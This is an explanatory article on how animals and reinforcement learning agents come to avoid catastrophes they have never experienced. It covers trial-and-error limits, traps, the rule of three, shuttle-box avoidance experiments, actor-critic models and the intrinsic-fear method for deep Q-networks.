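# How a learner can come to avoid catastrophes it has never experienced

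## Why trial and error fails when the first mistake is the last

In trial-and-error learning, an animal, a person or a machine comes to repeat actions that turned out well more often and actions that turned out badly less often. Psychologists study this process in animals as conditioning. Computer scientists have built it into reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that improve behaviour by trying actions and scoring the results with a number. In both fields, much of the learning comes from errors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in *How to Make Mistakes* (1995) that mistakes are in an important sense "the only opportunity for learning something truly new".

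A learner cannot learn from an error that kills it. A pedestrian who steps in front of a lorry may never get the chance to cross more carefully. Dennett noted this limit in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), where he wrote that learning from the results of one's actions serves an animal well "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". Yet animals and people avoid many deadly things they have never met. Most people who keep back from a cliff edge have never fallen off one. Their caution must come from something other than falling, and an artificial agent would also need another source to be as cautious.

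### Learning from outcomes

In Pavlovian learning, also called classical conditioning, a learner learns that one event predicts another. A cat that often hears a tin being opened before dinner comes to expect food at the sound, although nothing the cat does makes the tin open. In instrumental learning, the learner learns the effects of its own actions, as when the cat learns that scratching at the door gets somebody to let it out. Pavlovian learning is extremely widespread. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, notes that even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, can do it, while researchers have reported instrumental learning in far fewer groups of animals. The two are not always easy to distinguish, since an animal that repeats a rewarded action may simply have learned that the experience of acting predicts the reward.

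A response learned in either way can also fade when the outcome that taught it no longer follows, which is called extinction. If the tins hold only paint for a few weeks, the cat gradually stops coming.

Both kinds of learning need the outcome to happen. A learner can discover from its own experience that a sound warns of harm only if the harm has followed the sound at least once and the learner survived. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), a review of the psychological theories, lists this among the objections to explaining all avoidance by reinforcement because, as the psychologist Robert Bolles argued, a first encounter with danger in nature can be fatal.

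Reinforcement learning describes much the same process in its own terms. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that signals how good the action was, like points in a video game. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A very simple policy might be "take an umbrella when the sky is grey". Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn about them, such as ordering an unknown dish instead of the usual one. A prior is what a learner assumes, or is disposed to do, before it has any evidence of its own. For example, a traveller who boils the water on the first evening in a strange town is acting on a prior.

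The danger in trial and error comes from exploration. The algorithm R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every action whose results it does not yet know well, so it treats unfamiliar actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the guarantees for such methods generally assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other or, informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". But a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot get itself back in the air, and most physical systems would break before an algorithm had explored very much. A person learning to fly a model helicopter instead lifts it slightly, sets it down again, and stays low enough that switching it off would do no damage. But such a novice already knows,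 without having learned it by wrecking helicopters, that height is dangerous.

### Catastrophes, traps and three kinds of inexperience

From here on, a catastrophe means a harm that nothing can undo and that no later success can make up for. This definition follows *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A trap is a state from which a learner can never get back to doing well, however good its later decisions are. Traps need not be violent. A skier who has gone down into a valley with no lift and no path out is in a trap, even if unhurt.

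A harm that a learner has never experienced may be new only to that individual. A newly hatched chick has never met a hawk, but hawks have killed many chicks, and the survivors have had offspring. Or the harm may be new to the learner's whole kind but well known to others. For example, a company might send the first delivery robot of its type to work beside a canal. No such robot has ever fallen in, and the company's accident records contain no warning, but any passer-by could explain what water does to electronics.

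Some harms are new to everyone. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. The fear turned out to be groundless, but no experiment with a full-sized bomb could have safely settled the question. Bostrom concludes that trial and error is unworkable for dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, and that foresight has to replace it. He also expects people's fear of such events to be badly calibrated, since nobody has ever witnessed one. Experience of smaller events can sometimes help, however, as when smaller meteor impacts are used to estimate the risk from a species-destroying one. The chick, the robot and the bomb-makers all lack their own experience of the harm, but they differ in whose experience they could use instead.

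### What a clean record is worth

A learner might hope to discover from its own record that an action is safe. It has done the thing many times and nothing terrible has happened. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much comfort this should give, the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons. Suppose that every trial carries the same risk p of an accident, independently of the others. The probability of no accident in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

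(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3 in n. Eypasch and colleagues applied this to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest.

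A surgeon can learn from an accident that harms a patient, but a learner destroyed in an accident can't learn from it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it. To establish from its own trips, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than 1%, the robot needs 300 trips without an accident. The probability that it survives 300 trips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so about 95% of such robots would be destroyed before they had enough evidence.

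The 5% follows from the rule, which chooses n so that a risk of 1% would produce a clean record only one time in twenty. When the accident destroys the learner, only survivors have clean records, so only one learner in twenty survives. The proportion is the same for smaller risks. Bounding a risk at 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, and if that is the true risk, only about one learner in twenty completes them. A shorter record is easier to survive but gives only a loose bound on the risk. About 90% of the robots get through ten trips, but the 95% bound is then still roughly 26%.

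A learner that can look back over its own history will find no fatal accident there, however high the risk was. Dennett similarly observes that evolution's failures mostly drop out of view. By his figure, over 90% of all creatures died childless, so none of them is anyone's ancestor. A long record of survival is still evidence of low risk, since long survival is unlikely where the risk is high. But it is evidence only about the actions the learner has repeated. This inference assumes that the risk stays the same from trial to trial, and the risk may change when the learner explores by trying something new.

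Average rewards per trip can also hide the problem. In the robot example, a successful delivery earns 100 points, less one for each time step. The short route through the crowd takes 10 steps and the safe route takes 20. After allowing for the 1% of trips that end in destruction, the short route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. An agent that compares these averages will choose the short route. But a robot that always takes the short route can expect no more than 8,910 points over its working life, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

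Baumann and colleagues show that ruin can also come without any single fatal event. A player stakes everything on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, so almost every player's wealth drifts towards zero. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes an average over many possible runs, but a learner in the world gets only one run. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they discuss, trained on this game, ended with less than it started with.

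If trials are too few or too dangerous, an estimate of the risk has to rely on the prior, often more than on a record without accidents. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that doctors have given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of serious reactions at 1.8%. A statistician who starts from the old agent's rate of 0.15%, with suitable uncertainty around it, gets an upper bound of 0.11% from the same 167 patients. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different estimates when the count of accidents is zero.

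### Two doors

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a short argument that even a very clever learner cannot avoid this problem by choosing its trials well or reasoning harder about the results. In its example, the learner's first output sends it either to "heaven", where it gets full reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none.

A learner faces two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a room where the learner earns one point a day for ever, and the right door kills it. In the other world, the doors are swapped. The two worlds are indistinguishable until the learner chooses. If it opens the left door with probability q, then over T days it can expect to earn qT points in the world where left is safe and (1 − q)T points in the world where right is safe. These add up to T whatever q is, so in at least one of the worlds the learner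 can expect no more than half of the T points available. A learner that always goes left earns every point in one world and none in the other, while one that tosses a coin has an even chance of dying in both.

More intelligence does not help, because the learner cannot observe any difference between the worlds until after the door has opened. Staying outside does not solve the problem either. If waiting earns a quarter of a point a day, the learner survives but gives up three quarters of a point every day, forever. Plaut and colleagues make the general point that an agent cannot ignore an action nobody has tried, since it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it either, because it might lead to disaster.

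*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states the argument in terms of regret, the gap between the reward a learner collects and the reward the best policy would have collected in the same world. Where mistakes are survivable, a good algorithm's average regret per day shrinks towards zero. If the wrong door only bruised the learner, for example, it could avoid that door after the first bruise. If the wrong door is deadly, total regret keeps growing in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds. Much of the theory avoids this result by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes, after which the learner starts afresh as in a video game.

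In Kosoy's version, the learner faces the choice again every day, so even a lucky first guess is not enough. If a learner has found the safe door but still explores by picking a door at random on one day in a hundred, it has a 0.5% chance of opening the deadly one each day. Half of such learners die within about 140 days. Kosoy notes that algorithms that explore at random in this way eventually enter every trap they encounter.

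A prior does break the tie. A learner that starts out convinced that right-hand doors are deadly will do perfectly in the world where they are and die at once in the other, and it has no safe way to check which world it is in. A prior can also keep a learner following an arbitrary policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives an extreme example for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. The paper constructs a prior under which any departure from some arbitrary policy very probably leads to hell. The agent follows that policy as long as it keeps earning more than a small minimum. Nothing it observes weakens the belief, because it would have to depart from the policy to find evidence against it.

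### Where the missing information can come from

The learner has to get information about which door is deadly from some source other than trying the doors itself. Natural selection can supply it by building in reactions that saved the learner's ancestors, and a designer can do something comparable for a machine. The learner can also watch what happens to others or use accounts they leave. A mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask what to do, may know which door is safe, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) contains theorems about learners that let a mentor explore for them. Sometimes a survivable event, such as a smell or a near miss, tends to accompany the deadly one, and the learner can study that instead. General caution toward unfamiliar things requires less specific knowledge than any of these, but a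 cautious learner misses whatever good things the unfamiliar had to offer. The learner can also try out the action in imagination or in a simulator. Dennett calls creatures that do this Popperian, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our place. But Dennett adds that the inner testing ground must already hold a great deal of information about the outer world, and that we need to explain how it got there without invoking a miracle.

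## Why animals keep avoiding a danger that no longer appears

After a lorry knocks down a cyclist at a junction, the cyclist may take a longer way home for years. Nothing bad happens on these detours, as the cyclist intended, but that makes the habit hard to explain. The cat in the previous section stopped coming to the sound of the tins once food no longer followed. When a learner avoids a harm, the harm does not follow either, so if avoidance worked like coming for food, it should fade with each success until the learner returned to the danger. Psychologists call this puzzle the avoidance paradox.

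The absence of a harm could reward avoidance, but only for a learner that was expecting the harm. Harms are absent nearly all the time, usually without strengthening whatever the learner is doing. For example, a cyclist's habit of eating breakfast does not grow stronger because no lorry hits the cyclist during the meal. The behaviourists who dominated psychology when the problem arose did not want to explain behaviour by expectations. As Krypotos and colleagues describe, behaviourist principles also ruled out treating an event that had not happened as the cause of a response.

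Experimenters usually study this puzzle with electric shocks. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists challenge dopamine detox trend with evidence from avoidance learning* describes a typical modern set-up, in which a tone and a light warn mice in a two-chamber box five seconds before a mild shock to the feet. Moving to the other chamber during the warning prevents the shock and is called avoidance, while moving after the shock has begun ends it and is called escape. An animal can also avoid a shock by staying where it is. Rats prefer dark places to bright ones, but a rat that receives a shock on entering a dark compartment will often stay in the bright one next time. Psychologists call this passive avoidance, and they call moving to safety active avoidance.

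### The dogs that kept jumping

The best-known experiments used dogs. In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne reported training 30 of them in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier. The lighting changed as a warning, and ten seconds later a strong shock came through the floor and lasted until the dog jumped over the barrier. Training continued until a dog had avoided the shock ten times in a row by jumping before it began. At first the dogs were slow even to escape, but Solomon recalled in *Punishment* (1964), a published lecture on this research, that many dogs in the shuttle box began their run of successes after only 5 to 15 trials.

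Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne then tried to get trained dogs to stop jumping. They turned off the shock but kept giving the warning, and the dogs went on jumping for a long time. On some trials they also blocked the way, so that a dog had to stay through the warning and could learn that no shock followed. Dogs that had no longer seemed afraid showed fear again when they could not jump. In another test, the experimenters electrified the compartment the dogs jumped into, so that a dog got a shock only if it jumped. Many jumped anyway. Neither blocking the dogs nor shocking them for jumping reliably ended the behavior, though combining the two worked better.

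The dogs' reaction to punishment also appeared in other experiments. Solomon wrote that when an experimenter punishes an avoidance response with the same unpleasant event that first taught it, the response generally becomes stronger at first. After several punishments it may weaken, "but not always". In an experiment by Carlsmith that Solomon describes, some rats learned to run to avoid a shock and others to avoid a loud horn. Carlsmith then punished the rats for running, using either the shock or the horn. Rats punished with the one they had learned to avoid kept running longer than rats punished with the other. Solomon called the phenomenon puzzling. Perhaps the familiar punishment recreated the conditions in which running had been the right thing to do.

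Every one of these dogs had received shocks, usually several, and survived them, although someone who saw only the later trials might think the dogs had never met the danger they were avoiding. The experiments can explain how an animal keeps up its avoidance, but not how avoidance begins in an animal that has never come to harm. They matter here because a learner that gets its caution from some other source also has to keep it, perhaps through a lifetime in which the danger never appears.

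### Relief from fear

In the 1940s the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed two-factor theory, which explains avoidance without relying on absent events. It combines the two kinds of learning from the previous section. The dog first comes to fear the warning light through Pavlovian learning, because a shock has followed it. It then learns to repeat whatever gets it away from the light, which is instrumental learning, because getting away reduces its fear. This drop in fear actually occurs on every successful trial, so it can reinforce the jump. On this theory, the dog jumps to escape the frightening light, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

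Mowrer extended the theory to passive avoidance. If a rat has received a shock for pressing a lever, the sight and feel of the lever become frightening, and the rat can reduce its fear by moving away. The frightening cues come from the rat's own behaviour instead of from a lamp or buzzer, but the learning works the same way.

Two-factor theory also influenced exposure therapy, in which a patient stays in a feared but harmless situation. If relief reinforces avoidance, a patient who leaves while still terrified should become more likely to avoid the situation in future, so therapists tried to keep patients there until they had calmed down. According to Krypotos and colleagues, later studies found that patients improved about equally whether they ended the sessions with high or low fear.

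This was one of several signs that fear and avoidance don't always rise and fall together. In 1963 Kamin and two colleagues measured rats' fear of a warning signal by playing it while the rats pressed a lever for food, since frightened rats press less. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row were less disturbed by the signal than rats that had done so 9 times. This is a problem for Mowrer's theory that fear drives the jumping and relief rewards it. On that theory, a calm animal has neither a motive to jump nor a reward for doing so, and should stop.

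A defender of the theory can reply that a calm-looking animal may still be afraid. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, suggests that fear is best understood as a central state or an expectancy rather than an outward reaction. This removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test, unless researchers can detect the fear in some way other than watching the animal avoid the danger.

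Relief from the warning does not seem to be necessary either. Animals readily learn to avoid a shock even when the warning signal continues after they respond. A tendency to avoid something can also develop without any reward for avoiding it. In an experiment by Krypotos and others, people saw pictures of two objects, one always followed by a shock and the other never. The experimenters then removed the electrodes from the participants' hands and had them make symbolic movements towards or away from the pictures. Participants were faster to avoid the object that had preceded the shock and approach the other one than to do the reverse, even though they could no longer be shocked and their responses did not remove the pictures. Pavlovian learning alone had apparently produced the tendency.

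### Avoidance without a warning

Another difficulty came from experiments with no signal to escape from. The psychologist Murray Sidman gave rats brief shocks at fixed intervals, with no light or tone beforehand. Each press of a lever postponed the next shock. A rat might get a shock every five seconds if it did nothing, but none for twenty seconds after each press. The rats learned to press steadily and so avoided most of the shocks.

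Two-factor theory can explain this if the passage of time itself acts as a warning. If each press delays the shock by twenty seconds, the animal has never been shocked two seconds after a press, but it has often been shocked twenty seconds after one. The feeling that a long time has passed since the last press could therefore become frightening, and pressing again would bring relief by restarting the delay.

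In 1966, Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline designed an experiment to remove even this signal. They gave rats shocks at random times, so that a shock was no more likely after a long wait than after a short one. Pressing a lever switched the rat to a second random schedule with fewer shocks, until the next shock switched it back. Sometimes a shock came immediately after a press, but the rats still learned to press. Herrnstein concluded that animals can learn from a reduction in the rate of shocks, without fearing a signal.

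But Hineline later found that rats would also press a lever that only delayed a shock, without reducing the total number of shocks. A lower shock rate is therefore enough to teach avoidance, but it is not necessary. The shock rate also does not explain why Solomon's dogs kept jumping after the experimenters switched off the shock, because the rate was then zero whether or not a dog jumped. A dog could still be comparing its present safety with the shock rate it remembered, but that explanation depends on the dog expecting shocks if it did not jump, and a dog that always jumps never updates that expectation.

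### The sound of the all-clear

When a dog jumps the barrier in time to avoid a shock, it sees a different compartment and feels itself at rest. If these sensations have never come before a shock, they can become safety signals, just as an all-clear siren becomes welcome to people in a bombed city. They would then reward the dog every time it avoided the shock.

Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed that animals learn about signals of safety. Their dogs jumped over a barrier when they heard a tone that had come before shocks, but held back when they heard one that had come when there was no shock. Other findings fit the idea that safety is attractive in itself. Rats are quicker to learn to press a bar if pressing it gives them access to a safe place than if it only cancels the shock. They also prefer a compartment where a light comes on before each unavoidable shock to one where the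 shocks come without warning. The light doesn't prevent any shocks, but the rats can relax when it is off.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, an influential theory of Pavlovian learning, offers a reason why a safety signal could also preserve the memory of the danger. In this model, an animal learns only when an outcome surprises it, and its prediction is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present. Suppose the warning light predicts 10 units of shock and the feeling of having jumped has come to predict −10. Together they predict zero, so the animal is not surprised when no shock comes and does not revise what it has learned about the light. This is a simplification, because a dog sees the light before it jumps and has at least a moment to learn about the light alone. But it shows how a learner can keep its fear of a danger signal intact if it never meets that signal without a safety signal.

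Jan De Houwer and colleagues suggested that people treat a response such as pressing a key more as a sign that a warning does not apply now than as an ordinary safety signal, which would mean that no shock is coming. They taught people that two stimuli, A and B, led to a shock, then that key X cancelled the shock after A and key Y cancelled it after B. On further trials, participants pressed key X and received a shock. This should have weakened their trust in X if it were an ordinary safety signal, but they still expected it to protect them after A. The idea has since lost some support because a difference in how often the experimenters had paired the stimuli with shock could explain another part of the results.

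### An expectation that is never tested

In 1973 Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed a cognitive theory that explains avoidance without a hidden reward. According to the theory, the animal prefers not to be shocked, and it expects a shock if it does not jump and none if it does, so jumping is the sensible choice.

The theory explains why the dog keeps jumping. After the experimenters turn off the shock, the dog's expectation about jumping comes true on every trial. Its expectation about not jumping is now false, but the dog never stays long enough to find out. The idealized learner in the previous section, which believed any departure from its policy led to hell, kept its belief for the same reason. Fear belongs to a separate, emotional part of the theory, so it can fade while the expectations stay the same.

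If this is right, an effective way to end unnecessary avoidance is to prevent it and let the learner see what happens, which psychologists call response prevention. Krypotos and colleagues report that animals and people who meet a feared signal while they cannot escape typically avoid it less afterwards. It also matters whether the learner believes it was unprotected. Someone who fears having a panic attack on a plane may manage the flight with a packet of tranquillizers in a pocket. The flight goes well, but it doesn't test the passenger's belief that flying unprotected is dangerous. The passenger can put the good flight down to the tranquillizers and may refuse to fly without them next time.

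Seligman and Johnston did not explain how expectations are connected with fear, so their theory could not account for the dogs that became frightened again when they could not jump. Peter Lovibond later proposed that expecting harm produces fear. A dog that is about to jump expects no shock and stays calm. If it cannot jump, it expects the shock again and becomes afraid. Lovibond assumed that all such learning consists of explicit knowledge about what leads to what. This makes it easy to see how people could learn avoidance from instructions, but it is a stronger assumption about a rat, which cannot report what it believes.

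### Fear and action as separate records

The theories so far do not make clear how an animal could lose its fear but keep its response without reasoning about what would happen if it didn't respond. The actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, shows one way. Its critic learns to estimate how good or bad each situation is, while its actor learns which action to choose there. The critic corresponds roughly to Pavlovian fear in Mowrer's theory, and the actor to instrumental learning.

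The critic's estimate for a situation s is its value, V(s), the total reward it expects from that point on. When shocks are likely the value is negative, so a very negative V can stand for strong fear. After each action, both parts use the same prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives future rewards less weight than immediate ones. The error δ is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if they turned out worse. The critic then moves its estimate some way towards the outcome, and the actor changes its preference for the action it took:

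V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

preference ← preference + βδ

The numbers α and β set how fast each part learns. The actor usually chooses the action with the higher preference.

In a simplified shuttle box, a shock counts as −10 and a safe landing as 0. Either outcome ends the trial, so V(s′) is 0. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that the animal stays put on the first two trials and then starts to jump. The last column gives the preference for jumping minus the preference for staying.

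| Trial | Action | Reward r | V(warning) before | Error δ | V(warning) after | Lead of jumping over staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | −10 | 0.0 | −10.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | stays | −10 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | jumps | 0 | −7.5 | +7.5 | −3.8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | jumps | 0 | −3.8 | +3.8 | −1.9 | 13.1 |
| 5 | jumps | 0 | −1.9 | +1.9 | −0.9 | 14.1 |
| 6 | jumps | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 14.5 |
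| 10 | jumps | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

On the first two trials, the shocks teach the animal to fear the warning and make it less inclined to stay. On the third trial, the animal jumps and nothing happens. The reward is zero, but the critic's prediction was −7.5, so the error is +7.5 and the actor's tendency to jump grows stronger. The absence of a shock can reinforce the jump because the animal expected something bad. The cyclist had no such expectation at breakfast, so the absence of lorries there reinforces nothing.

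As the successes continue, the critic learns that the warning now usually ends well, and the fear fades. By the tenth trial, V is almost zero. The errors are now too small to strengthen the jump any further, but nothing weakens it either. In Mowrer's theory, a response that no longer brings relief should extinguish. In the actor-critic, a response weakens only when the result is worse than expected, and a calm animal that jumps and finds nothing gets what it expected. A cat that comes to the tin expects food, so finding none produces a negative error and weakens the response.

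Every row after the second would be unchanged if the experimenter had switched off the shock after trial 2. As long as the animal jumps, it receives the same rewards in a dangerous box as in a harmless one, so the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

This simple version does not reproduce everything the dogs did. If the experimenter starts to punish jumping after trial 10, the error is −10 at once and the preference for jumping falls, whereas punishment often made real animals respond more strongly at first. The model does keep jumping into the shock, because the errors shrink as the critic comes to expect the punishment, and jumping's lead over staying settles at 5 points instead of disappearing. Response prevention usually reduces avoidance, which the simple version also fails to explain. If something blocks the jump when V is already near zero, and no shock comes, the error is near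 zero and the actor learns almost nothing. An animal with Seligman and Johnston's expectations would learn a great deal from the same trial, because it would see that staying is safe. Animals therefore probably learn something about the consequences of not responding that this version of the actor-critic leaves out.

### When avoidance does fade

Not all avoidance is as persistent as that of the dogs in the shuttle box. Solomon describes an experiment by Harold Schlosberg in which rats could avoid a shock by flexing a paw, which is nearly a reflex that the shock itself triggers almost at once. Whenever a rat avoided the shock, the response became weaker. After a few more shocks it returned for a few trials and then weakened again, and the rats never avoided more than 30% of the shocks. By the reasoning behind the paradox, all animals should behave this way. In a circular maze, however, rats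 that avoided a shock by running became more likely to run the next time.

Solomon found the same pattern in other species. In one experiment, 30 dogs that had to lift a forepaw took roughly 200 to 600 trials to reach a standard of 20 avoidances out of 20. People often failed to learn to avoid a shock by twitching a toe, but learned quickly when they had to move a knob along a slot. The responses that took longest to learn were also the quickest to disappear. Solomon concluded that slower, more deliberate actions make better avoidance responses than reflexes do. This limits what we can conclude from the dogs in the shuttle box, because their persistence depended partly on the experimenters' choice of jumping as the response.

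Persistence also depends on how easily an animal can notice that the rules have changed. Scheuer and Sutton (1973), in *Discriminative vs motivational interpretations of avoidance extinction*, trained rats to press a bar at a signal to avoid shock, then ended the connection between pressing and safety in three ways. The rats kept pressing longest when shocks came on a variable schedule. Scheuer and Sutton argued that the differences reflected what the rats could tell apart rather than how strongly they were motivated. This fits Carlsmith's finding that a new kind of punishment stops an avoidance response faster than the original kind.

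Jumping also takes effort, and avoidance can mean giving up food or time. In the actor-critic, such losses make it possible for the animal to discover that a response is unnecessary, but don't guarantee that it will. Suppose that each jump loses 1 point and the shock is off. V, the critic's prediction, then settles at −1 instead of 0. If the animal happens to stay, the result is 1 point better than predicted, and staying becomes more attractive. The next few jumps turn out slightly worse than predicted, which makes jumping less attractive. With the learning rates in the table, each time the animal stays, jumping's 14-point lead over staying shrinks by 1 point. If jumping lost no points, staying once would change almost nothing. But an animal with a strong preference for jumping rarely stays, so the habit can last for a very long time even when every jump loses points.

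Passive avoidance can kill the learner. Solomon mentions some preliminary observations of laboratory puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When only horsemeat was available, the puppies would starve to death rather than eat it. One mouthful would have shown them that the meat was harmless when nobody was there to punish them, but they avoided it even as they grew hungrier. Other experimenters found that cats and dogs could also starve after being shocked during meals.

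Researchers study such trade-offs with platform-mediated avoidance, in which a rat can step onto a platform to avoid a shock but cannot reach the food lever while it is there. *Female rats adopt a safety-first strategy in a high-conflict platform mediated avoidance* (2026) reports that female rats put avoiding the shock ahead of getting food when the two conflict strongly. Another animal weighing food against shock could leave the platform and find out that the danger has passed.

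### What researchers have kept

Interest in avoidance declined from the 1970s, and many researchers turned to Pavlovian learning about threats, which they could study without an animal's own actions complicating the result. Campese, Sears and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, argue that this narrower work made the basic learning mechanisms much clearer, and that researchers can now return to avoidance with a better understanding of the brain circuits. LeDoux and others argued in 2017 that Pavlovian learning, instrumental learning and habit all contribute to avoidance. They kept Mowrer's idea that an animal first learns about a threat and then learns what to do about it. But LeDoux rejects the assumption that a conscious feeling of fear has to drive the response, and prefers to reserve the word "fear" for the feeling.

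*Dual-System Free-Operant Avoidance*, which extends a theory that Perez and Dickinson published in 2020, also combines explanations that earlier psychologists treated as rivals. It deals with Sidman avoidance, in which an animal can respond at any time. One system controls goal-directed behaviour by tracking the correlation between the animal's rate of responding and the rate at which it avoids shocks, which is close to Herrnstein's view. The other learns habits from prediction errors, as the actor-critic does, and the sensations that follow a response become safety signals that reinforce the habit. An animal could therefore start responding because the response prevents shocks and later continue out of habit.

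The prediction error may have a physical counterpart in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many dopamine neurons become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse, much as δ rises and falls. In the mouse study that PsyPost describes, researchers recorded dopamine over several days of avoidance training in the core and a region of the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. If both areas carried the single error signal in the table, dopamine in each should fall at the early shocks, rise at the first successful avoidances, and then change less and less as the mice became expert. Measuring the two separately lets researchers check whether one such signal is enough, or whether different parts of the brain learn different things from the same escape.

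## Forgotten dangers and fears that are never tested

Avoiding a danger cuts off information about it, so a learner can lose a justified fear or keep one that is no longer justified. Consider a cyclist who starts taking a detour around a dangerous junction after an accident there. After years of easy rides, the cyclist may forget how bad the junction was and drift back to the old route. Or the council may put in traffic lights a week after the accident, and the cyclist may keep taking the long way home because they never find out that the junction is now safer.

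Which of these happens depends partly on how the learner stores what it knows. The actor-critic in the previous section kept a separate number for each situation, which changed only when the animal met that situation. A robot meets too many situations to list in a table, so modern reinforcement learning usually uses a neural network, which calculates all its estimates from one shared set of adjustable numbers. This lets the network apply what it has learned about one situation to similar ones, but training on one situation can change its estimates for another that has not come up for months. When a network loses much of what it had learned this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, whether or not the loss leads to any harm.

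### Falling off the same hill

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) examines how dangers are forgotten by the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learned to play Atari video games. A DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on a store of its recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of that disaster eventually drop out of the store. A bigger penalty for disasters does not help, because the penalty drops out with the examples. Keeping every experience does not help much either, because disasters become a tiny share of the data.

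Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show how a learner can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, takes a small step left or right each turn, and earns more points the higher it stands. Stepping over either edge is fatal. The solution is to step right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it began moving right at every height and fell off. This happened because, while it was avoiding the edge, it mainly experienced earning more points for standing higher. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians from time to time to remember not to.

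Their remedy, which they first proposed in 2016, was to give the agent a second network, the fear model, with its own memory. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm copies the last few situations before it into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The danger store is never emptied, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two stores, however long ago the last catastrophe was, and learns to estimate F(s), the probability that situation s will soon lead to catastrophe. The DQN then trains towards this target, which the paper writes without a discount on future rewards:

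y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The symbols r and s′ mean the same as in the actor-critic, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available in the new situation. The last term is the fear penalty, scaled by λ. In the hill game λ was 40 and a turn could earn at most 1 point, so a predicted danger of 10% subtracted 4 points, as much as the player could earn in four turns at the top.

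All the agents with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In a second game, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the ordinary DQN kept failing at a constant rate, and the fear model helped only if it covered enough of the moves before a failure. When it covered the last five, its warning sometimes came when the pole was already certain to fall. Covering the last 20 worked better. Training the DQN more often on its old catastrophes brought no improvement.

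The results on Atari games were more mixed. On *Asteroids*, the agents with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives. On *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they learned quickly, while the ordinary DQN never scored. On *Seaquest*, they scored more but died about as often as without the fear model, perhaps because they had found a way of playing that earned enough extra points to make up for the deaths.

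Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters dangerous situations with probability at most ε, an agent with an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ at 40, it could be 0.4, a large part of the maximum reward of 1. The guarantee is therefore weak for work that has to happen close to danger, such as the paper's example of a robot barber, where the best shave is only slightly different from a disastrous one.

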